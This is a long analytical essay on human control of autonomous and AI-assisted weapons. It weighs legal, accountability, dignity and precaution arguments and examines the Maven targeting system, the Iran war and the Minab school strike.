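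Governments have mostly dealt with mines by leaving them out. The American directive excludes them, as did the CCW draft of July 2024. The December 2025 version doesn't mention them, but it allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". A practical reason is that a separate treaty already bans anti-personnel mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined it. The ICRC's proposed ban would cover autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and the mine treaty defines anti-personnel mines in nearly the same words. The similarity suggests that the ICRC's objection to weapons that attack people has little to do with how sophisticated the software is.

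A ship's close-in defence gun, such as Phalanx, is much more autonomous than a mine in the ordinary sense, but people usually have better control over it. It fires at incoming missiles, over a small area of sea, for short periods when the crew expects an attack, and a sailor can switch it off. Nobody assesses each missile, but the crew has already judged that anything flying at the ship in that way is a threat. In 2013 Article 36 noted that the case for such guns rests on the crew understanding the sensors and controlling where and for how long the guns operate. The American directive exempts supervised weapons from its senior review if they defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or other objects.

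How much control a crew has over a gun that can fire on its own depends on the setting. In February 1991, the Phalanx gun on an American frigate, the USS Jarrett, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had launched as a decoy, and several rounds hit the Missouri. A crew that left the gun on automatic near a busy airport would have much less control over it than the same crew would on the open ocean.

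### Lost links and swarms

If a loitering munition loses its radio link before it strikes, it matters a great deal whether the operator had already picked a target. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target after losing the connection. The operator had chosen that target, so the software was only carrying out the operator's decision. If a munition instead starts searching for something else to attack, the software selects a new target when the operator can no longer intervene.

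The operator can still have some control over this second kind of munition by deciding before launch what it will do if the link fails. It could crash harmlessly, return, or search one small area for five minutes. A self-destruct timer would satisfy the December draft even without a working link, because the draft calls for timely deactivation "and/or" such a mechanism. But a timer only limits how long the munition can make mistakes. It doesn't help anyone determine whether a truck the munition has found is carrying soldiers. Article 36 therefore cautions against treating deactivation as a solution in itself.

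An operator can control what a drone attacks even without a link to it. If investigators are right, the Russian drone that attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no link, but an operator had chosen the petrol station beforehand. Anyone who thinks the attack was wrong should object first to the operator's choice.

One person supervising a swarm may not have time to check every target. If 50 drones each find a target within the same five minutes, the supervisor has six seconds for each one. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the supervisor can check ten and has to ignore the other 40 or approve them unchecked. A swarm of ten would leave just enough time for every check, so the draft's proposed limit on the number of attacks would improve control more than giving the supervisor an extra screen.

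Just Security describes a harder version. A brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. Under the American directive, the formation could count as a "specific target group" that a person has selected. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers each tank, or whether the drones would now be choosing their own targets. The answer probably depends on where the tanks went. If they are still in the same empty field, little that bears on the commander's judgement has changed. If some have driven into a village, the danger to civilians is much greater, and by Article 36's reasoning a person should treat what follows as a new attack.

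### Approval in seconds

An officer who approves a machine's recommendations is formally in the loop, but may have less control than the sailor beside the ship's gun. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a decision in which "the window to authorise is measured in seconds". If software has found a building, labelled it a command post and suggested a bomb, an officer with a few seconds can read the label but doesn't have time to consider whether it is right.

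Most of the rules leave this case out as well. The American directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, which would exclude most decision-support software. The CCW draft covers only weapons that work without an operator's intervention. The July 2024 version also included weapons that needed "only nominal human input" after activation, and Article 36 welcomed this for closing a loophole. The December 2025 text omits that clause, although it does tell states to reduce automation bias in the use of autonomous weapons. An army could therefore avoid the proposed limits by requiring a person to press a button, even if that person has no time to think first.

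A quick approval may still be meaningful if people examined the evidence earlier. Analysts might have watched a building for three weeks, so that the officer only has to confirm that no civilians have just walked in. The amount of time matters less than whether someone examined the evidence, knew how often the software is wrong, and could have refused. A military could check this by recording how often its officers reject the software's recommendations. If they never reject one, either the software is extremely good or the officers have stopped checking.

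American senators have proposed a defence bill that would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This rule could cover decision-support systems as well as weapons. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that the bill doesn't describe what that judgment would look like.

### Whether control before launch can be enough

Soldiers give up control of most weapons at some point. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and many missiles guide themselves over the last few kilometres. The legal scholar Mark Roorda therefore argues that existing procedures can keep autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. NATO commanders already follow a set process for choosing targets and weapons. He thinks nobody needs to supervise the attack itself if commanders send an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and that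 they are clearly to blame if they send it anywhere else. The philosopher Peter Asaro disagrees and wants a person to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person to be close to the attack in space or time, but they think he takes too much for granted about the commanders. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. The list includes its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could hack it, and whether anyone could switch it off at once. A busy general may not be able to consider all this, even if required to.

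The comparison with artillery also has a weakness. A gunner chooses where a shell will land and roughly when, but the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", according to an ICRC description that Article 36 quotes. The commander can make up for this before launch only by limiting what the weapon could find.

Control before launch can be enough for an attack that lasts minutes, against military equipment, in a small area the commander has recently seen. It becomes less reliable as time passes, even with perfect software, because the situation can change. Suppose a commander launches a drone at noon to hunt tanks for six hours, and the two sides agree a ceasefire at two o'clock. The drone may still recognise tanks flawlessly, but the commander no longer wants it to attack them. Enemy soldiers may also surrender, and refugees may start using a road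 that was empty that morning. Somebody therefore needs a way to stop an attack that lasts hours.

### The complaint that the term is vague

Many critics think "meaningful human control" is too vague to be useful in a treaty. Just Security calls it as ambiguous as the American formula. Its defenders don't really deny this. Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would raise the same question, and that the phrase was always meant to start a negotiation about the details. The law of war already relies on similarly vague words. For instance, commanders must not cause "excessive" civilian harm, and no treaty sets a numerical limit.

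This is a fair answer to people who object only to the word "meaningful". But vague words also let governments appear to agree when they don't. In 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that the phrase was spreading without the words "over individual attacks". Without them, the phrase could mean control over a weapon in general or control over each attack, so two governments could sign the same promise and one could still send out the six-hour drone.

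Human Rights Watch now says the substance matters more than the specific term. The limits in the CCW draft are useful because a court can more easily check how large an area the commander set, and whether the drone stayed inside it, than decide whether control was meaningful. But the draft gives no maximum area or time, and no single figure would suit both the open sea and a city. Governments could set separate limits for naval defences and for attacks on land.

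### The fear of losing useful defences

A rule on human control could outlaw weapons that protect people, such as ship guns and missile defences, if it required a separate human decision about every incoming missile, which a crew would have no time to make. Few of the proposals require this. The elements that Article 36 lists allow one decision to cover several targets in the same attack, and the ICRC counts missiles among the objects that autonomous weapons could lawfully attack.

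The proposed limits would still rule out some useful weapons. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would prohibit an autonomous gun that fires at infantry crossing a minefield or a fenced border, even if civilians almost never go there. Article 36's approach would also make it hard to send drones on long searches for mobile missile launchers. Supporters have to argue that the protection for civilians outweighs the military disadvantage.

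If a rule required every drone to have a working link to its operator, an enemy could disable all of them with a jammer, and an army that obeyed the rule would be at a serious disadvantage. A sensible rule would let a drone that loses its link continue towards the tank its operator had chosen, and destroy itself if it could not find that tank. It would not let the drone look for another target.

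## The arguments for requiring human control

People who want to require human control of AI weapons base their case on the law of war, accountability, human dignity, and the danger that faulty software could do a great deal of harm before anyone stopped it. One of these arguments can be sound even if the others fail, and they don't all justify the same rule.

### Judging an attack in advance

The fullest version of the legal argument is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It has four steps:

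1. International humanitarian law requires the people who plan or order an attack to check that the target is military, to judge that the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take all feasible precautions.
2. These judgements depend on the circumstances of each strike, and nobody can reduce them entirely to a formula.
3. A person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.
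4. That person therefore can't make the judgements the law requires, unless tight limits on the weapon leave few enough possible strikes to assess them all beforehand.

One objection is that people bear these duties and can meet them when they choose a weapon and set it up. A commander who sends a tank-hunting drone over an empty field has already considered the target, the danger to civilians and the military advantage. If she can't judge what the drone might hit, existing law forbids her to launch it.

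The ICRC accepts most of this. It holds that a person always makes the decision to attack, even with an autonomous weapon, and that the commander must assess every possible strike when activating the weapon. The disagreement is about how much a commander can foresee, which depends heavily on the target. A tank is a military object whenever the drone finds it, but a person's status can change within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to fire. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy loses protection while doing so, but one who steals them for personal gain does not, and a camera cannot detect the motive.

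Wounded soldiers are also protected. The ICRC fears that a swarm of drones targeting people would keep striking the wounded, which could break the rule against fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

Even a target that is clearly military can become unlawful to attack. Suppose drones are hunting radars to clear the way for bombers. The ICRC allows the commander to count each radar's contribution to the whole operation when weighing the harm to civilians. If the bombers turn back, destroying a radar beside a block of flats brings much less military advantage, but the drone's sensors detect no change in the radar.

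The legal argument is therefore strongest against weapons that target people or spend hours searching for a target. Some governments might say that no new treaty is needed, because a 1977 treaty already requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. The ICRC agrees that rigorous reviews should stop the worst weapons, but it also wants a new treaty because governments disagree about which limits existing law implies.

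### Who answers for a wrongful killing

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked who should face one here. His argument runs as follows:

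1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its programmers and commanders control what it does.
3. It is unfair to blame people for what they could not control.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because a machine that can't suffer can't be punished.
5. An army therefore may not use a weapon that is autonomous enough to escape its makers' and users' control.

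Critics reply that commanders and states remain liable whatever the machine does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a sufficiently senior person agrees in advance to answer for the machines' actions. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, published in the same journal as Sparrow's article, goes further, denying that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

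Sparrow anticipated that armies would probably blame the commanding officer, and he thought this risked punishing her for something she could not control. It is less unfair to blame a general who has volunteered to take responsibility. But Sparrow also thinks that families are entitled to know why their relatives died, and a general who accepted responsibility in advance can only tell them whom to blame. The proposal does have a practical advantage, since a general whose career depended on the drones would have a strong reason to insist on testing them.

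Sparrow compared the autonomous weapons of 2007 to long-range artillery, where the officer who fires accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He was worried about later machines, not today's drones. He compared those later machines to child soldiers, who can act independently enough to escape a commander's control but are too young to bear the blame.

To see whether anyone would be responsible today, suppose that a drone's software can recognise armoured vehicles but not surrender, and the drone attacks a column whose crews have hung out white sheets and are climbing out with their hands up.

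The designers are to blame if they hid this limitation or carelessly missed it. If the manual explained it clearly, by Sparrow's reasoning the army accepted the risk when it used the drone.

The commander's responsibility depends on what she knew. If she had heard that the enemy unit was about to surrender and launched the drone anyway, she is responsible for the deaths and may have committed a crime. If she had no reason to expect a surrender, her position is closer to that of an artillery officer whose shells land just as the enemy raises a white flag. International criminal law can also hold commanders responsible for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but that rule is hard to apply here because a drone can't commit a crime.

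The operator is responsible if he saw the white sheets on his screen and had time to stop the attack. It is hard to blame him if an enemy had jammed the link, or if his superiors had told him to watch 20 other drones at the same time. In the second case, his superiors bear some of the blame because they gave him an impossible job.

The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so it may owe compensation even if no individual committed a crime. But nobody can imprison a state, and few victims can force a foreign government to pay. Compensation also doesn't meet Sparrow's demand that a person answer for the decision to kill.

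Someone is therefore to blame in most versions of the case. But if the manual was accurate, the commander was careful and the link was jammed, no one is clearly to blame. Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. With today's drones, someone is usually responsible if the users understand the drones' limits. The problem will grow if armies adopt software whose behaviour even a careful commander can't anticipate.

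In a Vatican address on 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV rejected the idea of giving AI systems legal personhood, which some people support. "Machines are tools, not persons," he said, according to *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). Legal personhood might seem to provide someone to blame, but he warned that it could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity".

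A rule that a person must approve every attack would not fully solve the problem either. Sparrow gave the example of a fighter pilot who fires because software has marked an aircraft as hostile. If the software was wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame. The same difficulty arises with decision-support systems such as Maven.

### Being killed by a calculation

Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, so it is not obvious what right a drone violates when it kills one. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) answers that in war the right to life means a right not to be killed arbitrarily, unaccountably or inhumanely, and that it can be understood as a right to human dignity. The argument from dignity can be set out like this:

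1. Everyone has a claim to be treated as a person and not as an object, even someone whom the enemy may lawfully kill.
2. Respecting that claim requires that somebody capable of understanding what a human life is worth decides to take it.
3. A machine that compares sensor readings with a target profile understands nothing about the person it detects.
4. A weapon that selects people to kill therefore violates their dignity, even if it kills only lawful targets.

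But shells and mines don't deliberate either, and often nobody on the other side ever sees the soldier a shell kills. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that even if autonomous weapons violate dignity, the violation will often be invisible in practice. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) also discusses critics who think campaigners should not rely on the idea of dignity.

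Supporters can reply that the gunner has already deliberated, so nobody expects the shell to. The gunner decided to attack the soldiers in a particular trench, whereas a person who releases a drone that hunts people has decided only that it may kill anyone who fits a description. Mines are a poor counterexample, since most countries have banned the kind that kills people. Sparrow objected to them partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

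This reply works, but it makes the difference a matter of degree. A gunner who shells a wood where enemy soldiers may be hiding knows little more about them than someone who sends a drone in to find them. The dignity argument is most convincing against a weapon that spends hours looking for people nobody has seen.

It is also unclear how widely people share this idea of dignity. The Strategy Bridge notes that some might call it distinctly Western and individualistic, and that China's written submissions to the UN expert group repeated essentially all of the ICRC's objections except this one. Religious opposition to autonomous weapons is broader. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups joined a 2023 statement calling for urgent action against "killer robots", though their reasons may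 have differed.

The Catholic Church has made the case most prominently. Pope Francis said in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. His successor, Leo, made AI in war a theme of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. He wrote that decisions to use lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", and that responsibility must be clear at every stage, from the designers to the people who rely on the systems. Both popes also worried that leaders may feel less of the moral weight of killing when an algorithm selects the victims.

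People who aren't religious can accept much of this. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* that the encyclical closely echoes established international law. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly to protect human dignity and partly because software may make more mistakes about some groups than others (algorithmic bias). Better software could in principle reduce the bias, but it would not answer the objection about dignity.

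### One fault in a thousand drones

The argument from precaution is about how machines fail:

1. Drones that run the same software share the same faults.
2. A single fault can therefore cause many wrongful attacks before anyone notices.
3. Engineers can't find every fault beforehand, because war differs from testing and enemies will look for faults to exploit.
4. Governments should therefore limit how much harm such weapons could do before a person can step in.

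Suppose that each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1 per cent chance a day of wrongly attacking civilians, independently of the others. There will be about ten wrongful attacks a day, and almost never more than 25. Then suppose that an army replaces the soldiers with 1,000 identical drones, and that there is a 1 per cent chance each day of conditions that make every drone mistake civilians for soldiers. The average is still ten wrongful attacks a day, but there are none on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 on the other day. There is also a 60 per cent chance that the first 50 days will pass without a mistake, and by then the army may well have concluded that drones are safer than soldiers.

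An army could respond by testing the drones and fielding them in stages. If it fielded ten first and the fault appeared, there would be ten wrongful attacks instead of 1,000. Engineers could then correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with soldiers. Soldiers don't always fail independently either, since a false rumour or an unlawful order can lead a whole unit to kill civilians.

These are good reasons to field weapons in stages, but they don't remove the danger. The army would have to use its first ten drones for about 300 days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears one day in 100. A country at war might not wait that long. An enemy that discovered the fault could keep it secret until all 1,000 drones were in use. The ICRC points out that hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make these systems less reliable in war than in peacetime.

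Some software is also harder to test. In a June 2026 paper, the ICRC singled out non-deterministic AI, which can respond differently to the same input, as especially unpredictable. A drone with such software could pass a test and still fail the next time in identical conditions, although a fleet of them might not all fail at once, which would reduce the danger of a single disastrous day.

Human supervision is little help if 1,000 drones attack within a minute. A limit on the number of drones works even if nobody notices a fault, because 20 single-use drones can carry out at most 20 wrongful attacks. The precaution argument therefore supports limits on scale at least as strongly as it supports human supervision.

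### The ICRC's demands

The ICRC (2021) warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are difficult to anticipate and limit, and it has called for binding international rules since then. It wants to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all others. The table lists each demand with the arguments that best support it.

| Demand | Main supporting arguments |
|---|---|
| Prohibit weapons whose workings and effects the user can't understand, predict and explain | Law, accountability, precaution |
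| Prohibit weapons designed or used to target people | Law, dignity |
| Allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships | Law |
| Limit how long the weapon operates, over what area, and how many attacks it can make | Law, precaution |
| Allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Law, precaution |
| Let a person supervise the weapon and switch it off in time where feasible, or else equip it to destroy or disable itself | Law, accountability, precaution |

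The ICRC compares using an unpredictable weapon to firing blind. It says that weapons with machine learning, and some swarms, are likely to be unpredictable. Its strongest example is software that keeps learning after launch. If the ban on unpredictable weapons covered all software trained on data, it could include most drones that recognise targets by camera. A treaty would therefore have to specify whether the ban covers all such software or only software that keeps learning after launch.

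Of the moral arguments, the case for banning weapons that target people has the widest support. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) concluded that the loss of human agency and dignity and the spreading of moral responsibility might together rule out such weapons. In August 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, called the targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" that the world was close to crossing. The ICRC also fears that criminals and terrorists would obtain these weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

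Landmine law is a precedent for treating people and objects differently. Governments restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996. Most then decided restrictions were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but they left anti-vehicle mines legal.

The restriction to places without civilians would probably hinder armies the most. An autonomous drone could not attack a tank parked in a village, even if a commander could lawfully hit the same tank with an ordinary missile. The ICRC says most autonomous weapons are already used only where there are no civilians, but that was easier when the weapons were mainly ship guns and missile defences, and it would be harder with drones over a battlefield.

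### If machines became more accurate than soldiers

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* says that new military technologies often increase the risks to civilians. But suppose autonomous weapons eventually made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

The legal argument would lose much of its force if autonomous weapons could reliably tell civilians from fighters. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* argues that campaigners should not rely mainly on this difficulty, because "technological fixes" could overcome it. Somebody would still have to judge whether the military advantage justified the expected harm, which is not a question of accuracy. But commanders also have a duty to take precautions, which requires them to choose feasible methods that minimise civilian harm, so they might sometimes be obliged to use an autonomous weapon. The ICRC says the same duty may instead oblige a commander to choose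 a weapon that a person can stop.

Sparrow's argument would still hold in principle, but it would matter less as wrongful deaths became rarer. Suppose that soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and somebody would answer for ten of those deaths, while machines would wrongly kill 20 and nobody would answer for any. Nobody would then answer for 90 of the deaths caused by soldiers, compared with 20 caused by machines. Sparrow could consistently reply that his principle is about whether someone could fairly answer for a death, not whether anyone does, but many relatives of the dead would still prefer the machines.

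Precaution would still matter because weapons that do less harm on average can do far more in the worst case. If the drones in the earlier example were half as likely to fail, they would average five wrongful attacks a day, compared with the soldiers' ten, but could still make 1,000 in a single day.

If AI weapons became more accurate than soldiers, the argument from dignity would be unaffected, because it never depended on accuracy. But its supporters would have to accept that soldiers would kill some civilians who would have survived if a machine had been used. The case for banning weapons that target people would then rest mainly on dignity and the danger of misuse. The case for banning unpredictable weapons would hardly change, because nobody could know that a weapon was more accurate than soldiers without being able to predict what it would do.

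## The case that AI improves military decisions, and the evidence

Some people think that machines can make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and that an army that refuses to use them will kill more civilians. There is good evidence that AI makes targeting faster. Outsiders can't tell whether it also makes targeting more accurate or more lawful, because the armies that use it haven't published a comparison with people doing the same work without it.

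### Robots without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of the argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He started from how soldiers behave. When US Army medical staff surveyed soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging their property. Only 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Those who felt the most anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

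Arkin's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war because they are frightened, angry, exhausted or grieving for friends.
2. A robot has no such feelings. It also has no life to protect, so it can wait to be sure of a target even if the delay gets it destroyed.
3. A robot can combine data from many sensors in the time a soldier needs to look at one of them.
4. Engineers could therefore build robots that obey the law more reliably than soldiers do, at least in some kinds of fighting.
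5. If those robots would save civilians, armies have a moral reason to use them.

He also designed software to do this, which he called an ethical governor. It would compare each proposed attack with prohibitions from the law and the mission's orders, and block any attack that broke one. Arkin didn't claim that such robots were ready. He has supported a moratorium until they can do better than soldiers, and he expected them to work beside soldiers on narrow tasks such as clearing buildings.

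It is fair to compare robots with real soldiers instead of ideal ones, but emotion may not cause most of the harm. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, who found that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". A robot without emotions can also act on a false assumption. For example, an ethical governor that forbids attacks on schools will not prevent an attack on a school that its map labels as a barracks.

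Obeying the law may not be enough either. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recalls a girl of about five or six who circled his team of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan with a few goats, apparently reporting their position by radio. He believes the law would have allowed them to shoot her, because she was taking part in the fighting. None of the soldiers considered doing so, but a robot that followed the law exactly might have fired.

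### Precision, advice and speed

The American government makes a more modest claim. Its 2018 working paper for the CCW talks, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed several ways software could protect civilians. Munitions could disarm themselves if they missed. Software could spot civilians near a target, or predict more accurately what a blast would damage. Homing weapons could miss less often. These claims are the easiest to accept, and someone could accept nearly all of them and still want to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

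In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went much further, predicting that AI would improve warfare by "reducing wartime death rates dramatically". He argued that wartime leaders make terrible decisions because they are under great pressure and know very little, and that AI advisers would help them make better strategic and battlefield decisions. His firm has invested in Anduril, so he stands to gain if armies adopt military AI. His description of wartime leaders is hard to dispute, but he gave no evidence from any war, and a leader with better advice may also order more attacks.

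Others think the faster side wins. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned strategist, taught that each side in combat has to observe, orient itself, decide and act, and that the side that does this faster leaves the other reacting to a situation that no longer exists. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Alex Karp of Palantir makes a similar argument about software, claiming that a system which cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

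Speed clearly matters for some targets. A mobile missile launcher can drive away minutes after firing, so even a perfect decision an hour later comes too late. Speed matters less for a naval base, which can't move. Speed can also take priority over good judgement. Scharre told Rodriguez that Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, had asked how America would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly.

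### Four meanings of "better"

Advocates of military AI promise different benefits, and each promise needs different evidence. Karp promises faster decisions, the American government promises more accurate ones, and Arkin promises more lawful ones. Andreessen promises all three, as well as wiser leaders.

| Meaning of "better" | What would show it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | Less time between finding a target and attacking it | Strong |
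| More accurate | Fewer mistakes about what a target is, and fewer misses | Plausible for some tasks, but no published error rates from war |
| More lawful | Fewer attacks that break humanitarian law, including its duties to check targets and limit civilian harm | No sign of improvement in the public record |
| Wiser about whether to fight | Fewer wars and campaigns that fail to achieve their aims | Very little |

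An army can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. In October 2019 American special forces raided the Syrian hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that, about 300 metres away, Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that the people watching the surveillance feeds had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The only survivor, who lost an arm, said the men inside were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly and faster than people could, but it could not identify the men inside.

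### Maven in the Iran war

Maven brings together data that analysts used to collect by hand. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how an operator uses it:

1. The software combines feeds from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals on one map. The American command for the Middle East was using 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
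3. The operator selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by factors such as distance, time and fuel.
4. The operator orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Maven also ranks lists of targets by priority. The New York Times reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, praised the process in March 2026 by saying that a person's part in it amounted to "left click, right click, left click". Staff had previously moved each detection by hand through eight or nine separate systems, and Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, said that collecting data took up 97 per cent of their time. Software that removes this work could give analysts more time to think about each target, but it could also give them so many more targets that they have no extra time for each one.

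American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI reduced work that had taken hours or days to seconds, but that people would always decide what to shoot, according to RTÉ.

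Maven's contribution to this is harder to determine. According to Breaking Defense, Stanley said that the campaign had "leveraged" Maven for its 13,000 targets, but that word could cover anything from finding a target to scheduling the aircraft. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites such as bases come from lists that analysts have built over decades. Many of the first day's targets were probably on those lists already.

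Emelia Probasco credits much of the American advantage to the volume of data and the skill of the operators, and she doubts that Maven is unique. "It's not rocket science," she told The New York Times, adding that China probably has something like it. Her scepticism matters because the figure supporters quote most often comes from her own 2024 study. In a series of exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The result is impressive, but it compares exercises with a war, and other computer systems had also improved in those 20 years.

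CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but CSIS's figures measure speed, staff and the number of targets, not mistakes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, according to Al-Monitor.

### Eighty-six seconds per target

The rate of attack limits how long people can spend on each target. If every team works around the clock, the average time is:

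seconds per target = number of teams × 86,400 / targets per day

A single team with 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each. Al-Monitor reports that the campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, so the table also shows the result for 400.

| Teams working in parallel | 1,000 targets a day | 400 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 36 minutes |
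| 50 | 72 minutes | 3 hours |

The Pentagon has not disclosed how many teams it used, so the 86-second figure does not show how long anyone spent on a target. The calculation also assumes that all the work happened on the day of the attack, but analysts could have spent weeks beforehand on the evidence for a base that had been on a list for years. The time limit matters more for new targets, which people must find, check and attack within hours.

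Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official who studies technology and war, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small", and that mistakes will follow. An army could give them more time by hiring more reviewers or attacking fewer targets. If it does neither, faster software will reduce the time people spend on each target.

### The school at Minab

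On the first day of the war, missiles destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it carried out the strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

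The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American target data still listed it as part of the base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found from satellite pictures that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

Many people at first blamed AI, but Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the analysts who had failed to update the list. The sources thought AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because software can compare old and new satellite pictures and search the internet, where an Iranian business listing mentioned the school. This is one of the better arguments for military AI, because people skipped a dull, repetitive check that a machine could do every night.

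Later reporting suggests that the analysts were less to blame and their superiors more. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that databases contained warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date. Cohen's sources say senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets, which would mean that people ignored correct warnings from the software.

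This doesn't clear AI completely. O'Connor summarises some news reports that list over-reliance on AI among the causes. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame, and noted that Claude, the language model inside Maven, does not directly create targets. AI may also have contributed indirectly. An army that can attack 1,000 targets in a day will use up its target list much faster than analysts can update it, so commanders have more reason to skip the checks.

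The Pentagon still had not published its findings in late November. By early July, it had not ordered the third stage of its usual post-strike assessment, in which analysts re-examine all the relevant intelligence. An American official told Cohen that a separate investigation had replaced it.

The missiles were accurate. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that the school was the direct object of a precision strike, not a building damaged by an attack on the base next door. Precision can protect civilians near a real military target, but not civilians whom an army has mistaken for one, so better guidance would not have saved the school. The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the strike amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

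A single strike can't show whether Maven made such mistakes more or less common. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia, where the American military introduced Maven's software in December 2017. Shabibi's analysis finds that civilian harm rose afterwards, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. The analysis is a fair response to claims that Maven's benefits are already proven, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia nine months earlier.

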